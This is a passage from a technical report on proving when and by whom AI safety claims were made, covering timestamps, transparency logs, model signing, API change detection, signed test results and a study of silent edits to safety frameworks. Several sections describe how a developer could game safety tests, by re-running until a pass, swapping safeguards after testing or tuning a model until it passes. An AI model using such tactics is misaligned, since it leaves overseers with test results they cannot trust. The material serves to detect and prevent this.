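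If Anthropic put the bare hashes from its ledger in a transparency log, a reader who had saved one 64-byte root could detect any deletion. Detecting one with the dashboard's checksum requires a complete old copy. The status and severity of each finding would have to stay outside the log's tree, because Anthropic updates them.

The operator of a transparency log also gives the submitter a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed time. If the entry never appears, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke the promise.

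The proofs do not stop an operator from keeping two logs and showing them to different people, because each log can be consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to trust the operator until they can compare the roots they have seen. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports the same limit for a prototype that stores audit records from AI systems. The prototype built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds and checked an inclusion proof in about four microseconds, but without an outside witness it could not rule out a second history or missing records. The computation takes little time, so the main difficulty is finding independent parties who will save roots and compare them. Sigstore, a signing system covered in the next section, also relies on a public log.

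### Anchoring in Bitcoin

A developer can avoid choosing a witness by putting its hash in Bitcoin, a public payment ledger that many independent computers copy and check. About every ten minutes, one of them adds a block of transactions with a short header containing the time, the Merkle root of the transactions and the hash of the previous header. This resembles Haber and Stornetta's chain, except that changing an old block would also require redoing the enormous amount of computing behind it and every later block.

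In 2016 the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd announced OpenTimestamps, free software that timestamps files using the Bitcoin blockchain. It combines a file's hash with many others in a Merkle tree and puts the root in one Bitcoin transaction. The proof is the list of steps that lead from the file to the header of the block containing that transaction. One of Todd's examples is a file with the text "Hello World!". Its proof ends at block 358,391, so the file existed by 28 May 2015.

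Bitcoin's rules require only that a block's time be roughly right. Todd estimates that the recorded time is very likely within two or three hours of the true time and almost certainly within a day. That is precise enough to show that a safety report existed before a launch the following week, but two laboratories would need RFC 3161 tokens to show which of them was first on the same afternoon.

Timestamps cost users nothing, because one transaction can cover any number of files and volunteer-run servers pay the fee. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reported that Todd had timestamped 750 million files from the archive. He used a single transaction, according to the title of his own post about the project. In a balanced tree of that size, each file's proof needs about 30 hashes to link the file to the Bitcoin transaction.

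The server replies within about a second, but the first reply is only a promise to put the hash in Bitcoin, which takes a few hours. Once the hash is there, the user should download the complete proof, because the early version is useless if the server disappears. The server can't forge a timestamp, though it can fail to deliver one. To check a proof without trusting anyone, the user needs a copy of Bitcoin's block headers that they have validated.

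*Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services* (Fassbender, 2026) proposes anchoring transparency logs in the same way, since a log's operator could otherwise backdate entries. The proposal is one person's draft, not an adopted standard. Anchoring prevents backdating past the anchor, but it doesn't by itself stop an operator from keeping two logs and anchoring both. Todd gives the example of someone who timestamps two conflicting versions of a chat and later shows whichever is more useful. The forecaster with 16 hashes used the same trick, which fails only if readers know the one place where the log's root has to appear.

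### No later than and no earlier than

All of these methods show that a document existed by a certain time. Brömme (2026) notes in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that an external anchor does not establish when the event it records took place. To show that a document was created after a certain time, the document must contain something nobody could have predicted before then, as Bayer and colleagues pointed out.

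The hash of the newest Bitcoin block works well for showing the earliest time a document could have been finished, because nobody can know the hash before the block exists. Suppose a tester copies the hash of a block from 9 a.m. into a report and gets a timestamp token for the report at 5 p.m. That exact version of the report dates from between those times, though Bitcoin's clock might be wrong by two or three hours. The mention of 1 July in Claude Opus 5's system prompt accidentally gave a similar earliest possible date.

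The tester could paste the new hash into an old report, so the hash has to affect the test itself. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and software generates the randomness from a starting number called a seed. If the tester uses the block hash as the seed, the model's answers depend on it, and an auditor with access to the weights can rerun the test and compare. The software must then reproduce its output exactly, which takes care on the chips that run large models. Using the block hash only to pick 500 questions out of 10,000 would be weaker, since the tester could have run all 10,000 a month earlier.

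Testers could also try again with another seed if they disliked the result. Bitcoin produces about 144 blocks a day, and each one gives them another chance at a flattering score. They can prevent this by announcing in advance which block they will use.

A model's weights can also set the earliest possible date for a report. Nobody can compute the hash of the final weights before they exist, so a report that contains this hash must have been finished after the last change to the model. Again, this limit applies to the finished report, not to the test runs it describes.

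### Regular commitments to a private log

After an incident, a developer may want to publish the record of what its AI agents did, and outsiders will want to know that nobody edited it. The developer could publish a hash of every agent's run as it ends, but rivals could then count the hashes to learn how many agents it uses. Participants in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI safety, proposed a way to avoid this.

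The developer keeps a private log and only ever adds to it. Every 50 milliseconds it publishes a short signed commitment to the log's current state, even if the log hasn't changed. Outsiders learn nothing about the log's size from these commitments. Later the developer can reveal one part of the log with a zero-knowledge proof. Without revealing anything else, the proof would show that the part was in the log at the time of a published commitment, and that the developer had only added to the log since then.

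An ordinary inclusion proof would not be enough, because its length reveals information about the log's size. A proof with 13 hashes, for example, means that the log has more than 4,096 entries. One participant suggested publishing hashes of random strings as decoys, and the same idea could make the zero-knowledge proof unnecessary. If each commitment covered a new tree with exactly 1,024 places, and the developer filled the empty ones with random values, every inclusion proof would have ten hashes. Each tree would also have to include the previous commitment, to establish the order of the commitments.

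The length of an entry can reveal information. Kao (2026) points out in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that a large record in a medical system may correspond to a scan or a long clinical note, and proposes evidence records of a fixed size.

Publishing 1,728,000 commitments a day is feasible, since at 32 bytes each they take up about 55 megabytes. The timing is precise to 50 milliseconds only if outsiders record the commitments as they appear. If the developer combined a day's commitments into a hash tree and anchored its root in Bitcoin, it could prove little more than the day each one was made. Brömme describes a general trade-off in which anchoring each record at once gives more precise times, but batching costs less and reveals less about the activity.

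The proposal is only a sketch, and the claim that it is feasible came from a participant who had asked ChatGPT. Another participant worried that any published signal might reveal something unexpected, such as how much activity drops when staff go home, and noted that the archive of commitments would be a valuable target if the hash function failed. Hashing each entry together with a long random value would mostly address the second concern. With 512 random bits and a 256-bit hash, practically any possible entry would match the published hash for some choice of those bits, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the real entry.

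A log can also miss events. Brömme suggests comparing the log with an independent count of the events it should contain. For example, if the system that controls access to tools counted 400 sensitive calls and the log has 392 of them, the coverage is 98%. The count has to be independent because one taken from the log would miss the same events.

A crash can also destroy records that the system has not yet saved to disk. Beshane found that saving each record before replying to the user cut the prototype's capacity from about 27,200 requests a second to about 240. A developer that saves records in batches avoids most of this slowdown but can lose the last batch.

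### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

Haber and Stornetta observed that if somebody breaks the hash function behind a timestamp, all the earlier timestamps made with it become doubtful, whereas electronic transfers already made remain valid even if somebody later breaks the method that protected them.

The solution is to get a new timestamp with a stronger algorithm while the old timestamp is still sound. The new timestamp shows that the old one existed before anyone could have forged it. Haber and Stornetta at first proposed timestamping only the old certificate. Bayer and colleagues corrected this a year later, because the certificate contains the document's hash, not the document itself. If someone later learned to make a second document with the same hash, the renewed certificate would fit both. The new timestamp has to cover both the document and the old certificate.

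*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) turned this into an internet standard, RFC 4998, which has two types of renewal. In timestamp renewal, the archive hashes only the old timestamps and gets a new one for them. This is enough when the authority's certificate is about to expire or its signature algorithm is weakening, and one new timestamp can cover thousands of old ones. When the documents' hash function is weakening, the archive needs hash-tree renewal, in which it must reread every document and hash it with a new function, together with all the earlier evidence. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents working software for both.

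How soon a timestamp needs renewal depends on what protects it:

| Evidence | What prevents forgery | If the signature algorithm breaks |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 token | The authority's signature | Fails without earlier renewal |
| Haber and Stornetta's chain | Hashes in other clients' certificates | Survives if clients' copies do |
| Inclusion or consistency proof | Hashes, and a reliable copy of the root | Survives |
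| Signed root of a transparency log | The operator's signature | Survives only if someone saved the root earlier |
| OpenTimestamps proof | Hashes and Bitcoin's accumulated computing | Survives |

The difference matters because a large quantum computer could break the most widely used signature algorithms, RSA and those based on elliptic curves. It would weaken hash functions much less. The best known quantum attack on a 256-bit hash would need around 2^128 steps to find a file that matches it. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published two signature standards designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. The security of SLH-DSA depends only on hash functions. The new signatures are larger, at least 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA and 7,856 for SLH-DSA, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. The extra size hardly matters for a log, because one signature can cover thousands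 of entries.

Anyone who holds RFC 3161 tokens with older signatures can renew them now, either with an authority that uses the new algorithms or by anchoring them in Bitcoin. Waiting is risky because the first successful attack may be kept secret. Anthropic and OpenAI, for instance, have not named the algorithms in which they found weaknesses in December 2026. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping two separate sets of evidence from the start, using different hash functions and authorities with different signature algorithms.

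Certificate Transparency logs can't change their algorithms. If one becomes unsafe, the operator has to freeze the log and should start a new one.

A timestamp can still be sound when its hash function is weak. After researchers produced the first public collision in SHA-1, an older hash function, Todd described it in the title of a post as "Still Good Enough for OpenTimestamps". An author who makes a collision has to create both files before getting the timestamp, so both existed by that date. However, a commitment made with SHA-1 is no longer binding.

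Secret commitments, such as the unopened entries in Anthropic's ledger, are harder to renew. An outsider who saved a hash can get a new timestamp for it, but only the developer, who has the document, can hash it with a stronger function. The developer would have to publish the new hash before the old function fails. Readers could confirm that both hashes belong to the same document only after seeing the document.

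## Signing models and test results

A digital signature can tie a file to a developer, which a timestamp doesn't do. For open-weight models, free software handles most of the signing process. Signatures are harder to use for models behind an API, because outsiders never get the file that a signature would cover.

### Signing open weights

An open-weight model is a folder that holds the weights, often in several files of many gigabytes each, along with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units (tokens) that the model reads. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains why older ways of signing software work badly for such folders. If a developer signs the folder as one block, it must hash everything again after changing even a one-page configuration file. If it signs each file separately, someone can mix correctly signed files from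 two versions of a model, and every signature will still be valid.

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, has a tool for models that avoids both problems:

1. The tool hashes each file. It can split very large files into pieces and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists the path and hash of every file in the folder.
3. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub. Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate service, issues a certificate that links a new signing key to that account. The certificate soon expires, so the signer has no long-lived key to lose.
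4. The tool signs the manifest, and Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, records the signature.
5. The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and log entry in one small file, which the developer publishes next to the weights.

After downloading the model, a user runs a command that checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, then hashes the files on disk and compares the hashes with the manifest. In Red Hat's demonstration, the check passed for a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model and failed after the demonstrator deleted one configuration file.

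In that demonstration, however, the signer was the person who had downloaded the model, not IBM. Anyone can sign a copy of anyone else's model, so the command requires the user to state whose signature to expect. A developer therefore has to announce which account it signs with, in a place an impostor can't easily copy.

The log entry also includes a time from a service that the developer doesn't run. Signing through Sigstore therefore shows that the weights existed by then, without an extra step. The tool also accepts ordinary keys and certificates, but those signatures have no log entry, so the developer would need a separate timestamp.

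Google, which helped write the tool, overstates its protection when it claims that the public log makes it impossible to show different users different models. A developer could sign two sets of weights under one model name and send each to different customers. Both signatures would appear in the log, but somebody would have to notice them. Outsiders also have to compare log roots, as with any transparency log.

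The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that users check a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it into memory. It also suggests combining the hashes in the manifest into a root hash, so that other documents can refer to the whole model with one value.

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, with the weights rounded to fewer digits so that it fits on cheaper hardware. Rounding changes every file and therefore every hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". Whoever made the copy can sign it, but their signature doesn't show that it came from the original.

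### Signatures on model hubs

In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry body, published a common format for these signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduces the format. The chip maker NVIDIA is the clearest adopter. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature.

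Fewer systems check signatures than create them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how servers load models, found that checking signatures when a model is downloaded "remains manual". Red Hat sells a component that checks signatures automatically before a server starts, if the server's operator turns it on.

Other hubs are further behind. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, that automatically signs a model when its author uploads it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* notes that developers designed the signing software so that hubs such as Hugging Face, a popular source of open models, could sign or check models at upload.

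The figures for Hugging Face are old and concern a different kind of signature, on commits (saved changes to a model's repository). *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so outsiders could see the site's "verified" label but could not check the signatures.

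Without signatures, people often date an open model by its commits. Git takes a commit's date from the computer of the person making it, and that person can set any date. A repository's owner can also rewrite its history and upload the new version over the old one. According to the 2023 study, anyone with access can also make an unsigned commit under another person's name. A signature would prove who made a commit, but it wouldn't prove when they made it.

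A commit's identifier is better evidence than its date because the identifier is a hash that covers the whole folder, including the fingerprints of the large weight files. An outside timestamp for the identifier therefore dates the weights too.

### Detecting changes behind an API

API customers can only check whether the answers still seem to come from the same model. Because a model's answers to the same question vary, a test has to compare two distributions of answers.

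Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built such a test. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own computer, and to the API. The test then scores the similarity of any two answers to a prompt by counting the positions at which they match. If S(P,P) is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, S(Q,Q) the average between two from the API, and S(P,Q) the average across the two sources, the test computes

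D = S(P,P) + S(Q,Q) − 2·S(P,Q)

D is close to zero when both sources run the same model. The tester compares many pairs of samples from the reference to find out how large D can get by chance.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at telling full-precision from half-precision weights. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) that served Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of no more than a dollar per audit. They accepted either precision as genuine and still flagged 11, including all four at Perplexity and three of Amazon's four. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

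A flag does not show why the answers differ. The cause could be quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the serving software. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed optimisations that change a model's answers. One was Together AI, whose four endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. Some APIs return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its most likely next tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and compared the averages of these values over time. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. On small models, the method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning.

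Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Nobody outside the providers knows the true number of changes. When the researchers asked about earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

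The method needs probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses ordinary answers instead. Providers can also block the method unintentionally. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which blocked one-token checks there. A dishonest provider could recognise the letter "x" and answer it with the old model. It could also swap the model on only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this case with prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

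A check of this kind could also miss changes to the filters around a model. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, might well give the same response to the letter "x", since only their safeguards differ. Detecting a change in safeguards requires prompts that trigger them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AI Watchman that uses such prompts. Every two weeks, it asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics, and measured the share of pages each model refused to repeat.

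Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on one Israel-related topic rose from 20% to 60%. On 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, or two pages, and GPT-4.1's rose to 30% soon after. OpenAI had announced neither change.

To rule out chance, the researchers reran some pages 100 times. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12, but never refused a control page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. The reruns show that by September the refusals were not due to chance. They can't show how often the model would have refused in August, because the researchers asked only once in each earlier round. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals probably did increase, but they do not know why. A year of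 weekly runs would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees, and asking each question 100 times would cost a hundred times as much.

Hourly checks can date a change to within about a day, while AI Watchman, which takes about ten days per round, can date one only to within a few weeks. Neither system can show that an API serves the model described in a system card unless somebody saved a sample of the tested model's answers at the time. A developer could publish such a sample with the card so that outsiders could run Gao and colleagues' test against it.

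### Signing a test result

The same signing format can carry claims about a model. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), an attestation in the widely used in-toto format has a subject, a type and a content field (the "predicate"). In a model signature, the subject is the list of files and their hashes. CoSAI adds claims of the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where P could be a test score.

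An attestation for a safety test could contain:

- the root hash of the model's manifest, and a hash of the safeguards and system prompt in place during the test
- the test's name and version, and hashes of its questions and of the software that ran it
- the settings, such as the randomness level and the tools the model could use
- the start and end times, the number of attempts and the score
- a hash of the full transcripts

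The tester signs all this and gets a timestamp for the signed file. The hashes prevent a common confusion between scores for an earlier checkpoint and scores for the released model, because the two have different model hashes. This works even when the weights are secret. If an outside tester and the developer each compute the hash themselves, and the same hash appears in the tester's attestation and the developer's release record, both documents concern the same weights.

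Signed test results are still mostly a plan. Google listed them among the next goals of its signing project, and CoSAI places detailed claims about tests and training at the last of its three maturity levels. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026), a position paper with no measurements yet, proposes a gate that would check such claims automatically and then allow, quarantine or block a model.

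### Secure hardware as the signer

A signed test report is only as reliable as the person who filled it in. One way to take that person out is to have the computer that runs the test sign the record. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operator can't read or change. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes how this could work for a funding agency that scores applications with a secret model:

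1. The processor loads the software into the isolated area and computes a hash of it, called a measurement.
2. An auditor sends a random number. The processor returns a report with the number and the measurement, which it signs with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The auditor checks the signature, checks that the random number is the right one, and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
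4. The model scores the application inside the isolated area, which signs a record linking the measurement, hashes of the input, the time and the output.

The random number sets an earliest date for the report, as the hash of a recent Bitcoin block would. The auditor still needs an outside timestamp for the finished record, since whoever operates the machine may control its clock.

Commercial services already run language models this way. Bicakci cites one from Microsoft and a published design from Anthropic, both meant to protect customers' data and model weights. Systems that use the hardware to document a model's history are research prototypes. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reviews three of them: Atlas, which logs training and use; Laminator, which produces signed statements about a model's properties; and AICert, which covers fine-tuning.

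Their own prototype uses no special hardware. A neutral platform trains the model, records the data, settings and results, and signs the record. To stop customers from tampering with the record, the platform doesn't let them run their own code, so for now it handles only simple classification and regression tasks.

Secure hardware moves trust to the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the isolated areas of such chips by watching side effects such as timing. Bicakci also stresses that the record certifies the process, not the quality of the decision. If a test is badly designed, the hardware will still sign the meaningless score.

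### A proposal for checkable system cards

In 2026 a post on LessWrong combined several of these ideas into a three-step plan, with one later improvement, for the most capable closed models. The post argues that the name "Model 4.5" might refer to different models from one day to the next, and that nobody outside the company can confirm which system the testers examined or whether their transcripts are complete.

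One proposal is to give every deployed snapshot an identity hash. The developer would put the hash in the model's name, and others could replay an answer with the randomness controlled. One machine can hash a terabyte of weights in under an hour. The hash would also have to cover the safeguards and system prompt.

Replay is harder because, as Chauvin and colleagues explain, a model's output can vary slightly with the other requests the server is processing at the same moment. Fixes exist, and *DiFR* (2025) shows that a shared random seed makes answers nearly reproducible, but the provider has to build its service to support them. Replay also requires the weights, so until they are released, only auditors with access to them can do this check. In the meantime, a provider could print the old model's hash above a new model's answers.

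Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, would go further and have the provider sign every answer together with the weights' hash, the time and a hash of the question. The provider could not then deny having given an answer. The format also numbers the answers in sequence, so a rival could buy two of them a day apart and learn how many requests that deployment had handled in between. The text is one person's proposal and not a standard. Sharif published it as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF, the internet's main standards body.

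Recording test runs in secure hardware is feasible for automated tests, since companies already serve models from such hardware. But a system card also reports work that no processor can record from start to finish, such as experts spending weeks trying to break the safeguards, or novices attempting laboratory tasks with a model's help. Developers would have to keep some transcripts secret because they contain dangerous instructions or because publishing the questions would spoil the test, but they could publish hashes of those transcripts. Tests run outside the hardware would not be recorded, so a developer could practice elsewhere, adjust the model until it passed, and record only the final attempt.

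The developer could put a copy of the deployed system in escrow and commit in advance to a schedule for releasing it. Once it was released, anyone could check the hash and replay the transcripts. Storing a few terabytes costs little, but protecting them costs far more, because a second copy of the weights is a second target for thieves. The developer would also have to deposit the serving software, and people replaying the tests years later might need the same type of chip.

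The post's example of a reveal condition is that public models are already stronger on every risk the developer tracks. This is safer than a calendar date, which could arrive while the model was still dangerous. But someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and it might never be. Anthropic's open-ended promise for two of its April documents has the same weakness.

A **zero-knowledge proof** would show that a model with a given hash produced a given answer, without revealing the weights. Generating these proofs has quickly become faster but is still slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. Chauvin and colleagues cite one from 2024 that takes several minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. At five minutes per answer, proving a test of 10,000 answers would take one machine about 35 days, and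 leading models are far larger. Bicakci regards the method as impractical for routine use with large models.

Proving only a sample of the answers would take less computation. The developer would first publish a hash of all 10,000 answers, and a later Bitcoin block would then determine which 100 it had to prove. If 5% of the answers were fake, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%. If only 1% were fake, the chance would be 37%, so sampling would be a poor safeguard in a test where a few dangerous answers decide the outcome.

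The parts of the plan are at very different stages:

| Part | Closest existing work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature for a model | OMS and Sigstore | In use for downloadable models |
| Signature on every answer | Sharif's format | Individual Internet-Draft |
| Test run signed by hardware | Confidential AI services | In use for serving models, research stage for tests |
| Proof of an answer without the weights | Zero-knowledge proofs | Research, too slow for large models |

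### What testers leave out

A signing system can cover only what testers write down, and they write down little. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 52 papers on good testing practice and turned their recommendations into a reporting framework that follows a test from design to publication. Under the framework, testers should document their protocol, pilot runs and checks for contamination (whether the model saw the test questions in training) before the run. During the run, they should log the settings and any differences between runs. Afterwards, they should report enough for others to repeat the test and record whether it is still maintained.

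The researchers also built a public tool that gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the report omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness level. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

The tool replaces a bare score with a full path that identifies the exact benchmark, subset and scoring rule, but it identifies models less precisely. To make results comparable, it matches different spellings of a model's name, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" in the paper's example. However, "gpt-4-0613" is a fixed snapshot from June 2023, while OpenAI has pointed "gpt-4" at different snapshots over time. Readers who want to know which model a tester used, and when, should keep the two names separate.

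The tool can't find unreported runs because its fields cover only what is likely to appear in published documents. Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run, pilot runs and changes made during a run to separate systems for registering tests in advance.

### False claims with valid signatures

CoSAI bases its guidance on the identity of the person making a claim. Users first decide whom they trust and then check the signature. If a claim turns out to be false, they trust that signer less in future, but this works only if somebody discovers that the claim was false. CoSAI also suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", which seems wrong, because a false score would be good evidence against the company that signed it.

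A dishonest signer's crudest option is to sign an invented score. Secure hardware makes that harder, but several subtler methods would still work. A developer could test the model with strict safeguards and sell it with looser ones, which readers would notice only if the attestation included a hash of the safeguards. The developer could also choose an easy version of a test.

A developer could also repeat a test until the model passed. Suppose a model has to refuse at least 95% of 200 dangerous requests, and its true refusal rate is 93%. It will pass by luck about one time in six. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 84%. The developer can then publish an attestation with the correct model hash and date and a real score. The defence is to register the test and the number of attempts before testing starts.

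It also helps if an independent tester signs a result for the same model hash, because a false claim then requires both signers to lie or make the same mistake. Independent second results are rare at present. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

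A signer can also try to disown a signature by saying that someone stole its key or took over its account. Sigstore's log makes this less convincing, because developers can monitor the log for signatures made in their name. If a developer says nothing about a signature for months and objects only after the signed claim proves false, readers have reason to doubt its explanation.

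## Web archives and unannounced edits to safety documents

Signatures and timestamps help only when a developer uses them. Most safety claims appear in ordinary web pages and PDFs, which the publisher can replace at any time. Readers who want the old text often need a copy that someone else saved.

### What an archive capture shows

The best-known collection of such copies is the Wayback Machine, run by the non-profit Internet Archive. Its software requests a page and stores the reply with the time of the request and a hash of the file. The hashes are in a public index, so a researcher can find the captures where a file changed without opening every one. Anyone can also use the Wayback Machine to save a page immediately.

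A capture is evidence that the file was at that address by the recorded time. It doesn't show when the file was first posted, which may have been months earlier. If two captures have different text, the file was edited at some point between them. If a developer changes a file on 5 March and changes it back on 10 March, and the archive saved it only on the 1st and the 20th, the captures will not show the change.

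Readers have to trust a web archive for the date of a capture, as they would trust a timestamp authority, but they usually get no signature to check. The Internet Archive has no obvious stake in disputes between AI companies and their critics, and it supplies sworn statements about its captures for use in court. Anyone who wants firmer evidence can download a capture and timestamp the copy, which makes later changes to the copy detectable but doesn't prove the original capture date.

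Web archives have no usable copy of many pages. A server may block automated visitors or send them an error page, and pages behind a login are not captured. Site owners can ask for captures to be removed, so a link to one may stop working years later. When the archive replays a page that builds its text with scripts, the scripts may fail and leave a blank, or they may load text saved on a different day and show the reader a page that never existed in that form.

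A PDF avoids the script problem because everything is in one file, but a capture of a page that links to the PDF doesn't include the PDF itself. ConductAtlas, a commercial service that tracks company policies, has an entry for an OpenAI safety page with the title and date of the company's safety framework but none of its contents, because the page doesn't reproduce them.

### Counting silent changes

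A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers change these policies without telling readers what changed.

The study covers twelve developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists the same twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Zhu identified versions from the developers' own pages and announcements, then from the Internet Archive's capture histories, and did not infer missing versions from gaps in the numbering. The collection has 43 framework files and nine companion documents, with a SHA-256 hash for each file retrieved. Fourteen files came from the Internet Archive, and Zhu could not find three known documents.

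Developers had replaced nine files at the same address or under the same version label. Most differences were trivial, such as a misspelled surname, but two were material, and both were in one Meta file. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, so it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones, and had changed the trigger for withholding a model. Both versions were labeled 1.1.

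For revisions with a new label, Zhu compared the commitments in twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A change counts as material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, who acts, the strength of the obligation, what the company will disclose, or the consequence of a result. Rewording at the same strength doesn't count.

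Each material change then gets a code based only on the developer's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog, an announcement or a marked-up comparison:

- **Announced:** a reader of the account would learn that this commitment changed, and in which direction.
- **Partially announced:** the account covers the commitment or its general class, but not the direction or substance.
- **Silent:** the account doesn't identify the change even by class.

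The strict silent revision rate is (S + P)/(A + P + S) and the lenient rate is S/(A + P + S), where A, P and S are the numbers of changes with each code. In the eight pairs with an account, A was 140, P was 134 and S was 118, so the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%. The headline figure of 64% therefore counts 134 changes as silent even though the developer at least hinted at them.

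Both rates depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu grouped changes by section of the document, the rates fell to 49% and 20%. Both rates also leave out xAI, which made 88 material changes in four revisions and published no account of any of them. Counting those changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

### How far the coders agreed

A Claude model first coded 710 rows, most of which tracked a single commitment from one version to the next, and Zhu then checked 244 of them individually. To test reliability, the same model coded all the rows three more times without seeing the earlier codes. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha among the three runs was 0.92 to 0.94 for whether a change was material, but only 0.76 to 0.80 for whether it was announced, partially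 announced or silent.

The weakest result came from two other Claude models, which coded a sample of 50 commitments. On the three-way choice, they agreed with the study's codes at 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff set as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced".

The lenient rate was 53% before Zhu re-examined the 249 rows on which the repeat runs had disagreed with the earlier codes, and 30% at the end of the study. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The 30% figure depends heavily on a judgement about how much credit a vague line in a changelog deserves.

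Zhu was the only human coder and calls this the most important limitation. The other coders were all Claude models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. Zhu has published the coding sheet, passages and instructions, so others could repeat the work.

### Do silent changes favour weaker commitments?

Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. These figures exclude 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 rewrite. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, the 230 make up just under half of all changes.

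Zhu compared the strict rates to see whether developers are quieter about weakenings than strengthenings. Developers made 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) silently, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). By Fisher's exact test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

That number overstates the strength of the evidence, because the test treats every change as independent although changes in one revision share the same changelog. Much of the gap also comes from one revision, Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, in which all six weakenings were silent but only two of the ten strengthenings were. Without that revision, 69% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings were silent. Weakenings were silent more often in seven of the eight pairs, but some of those seven include only two or four strengthenings.

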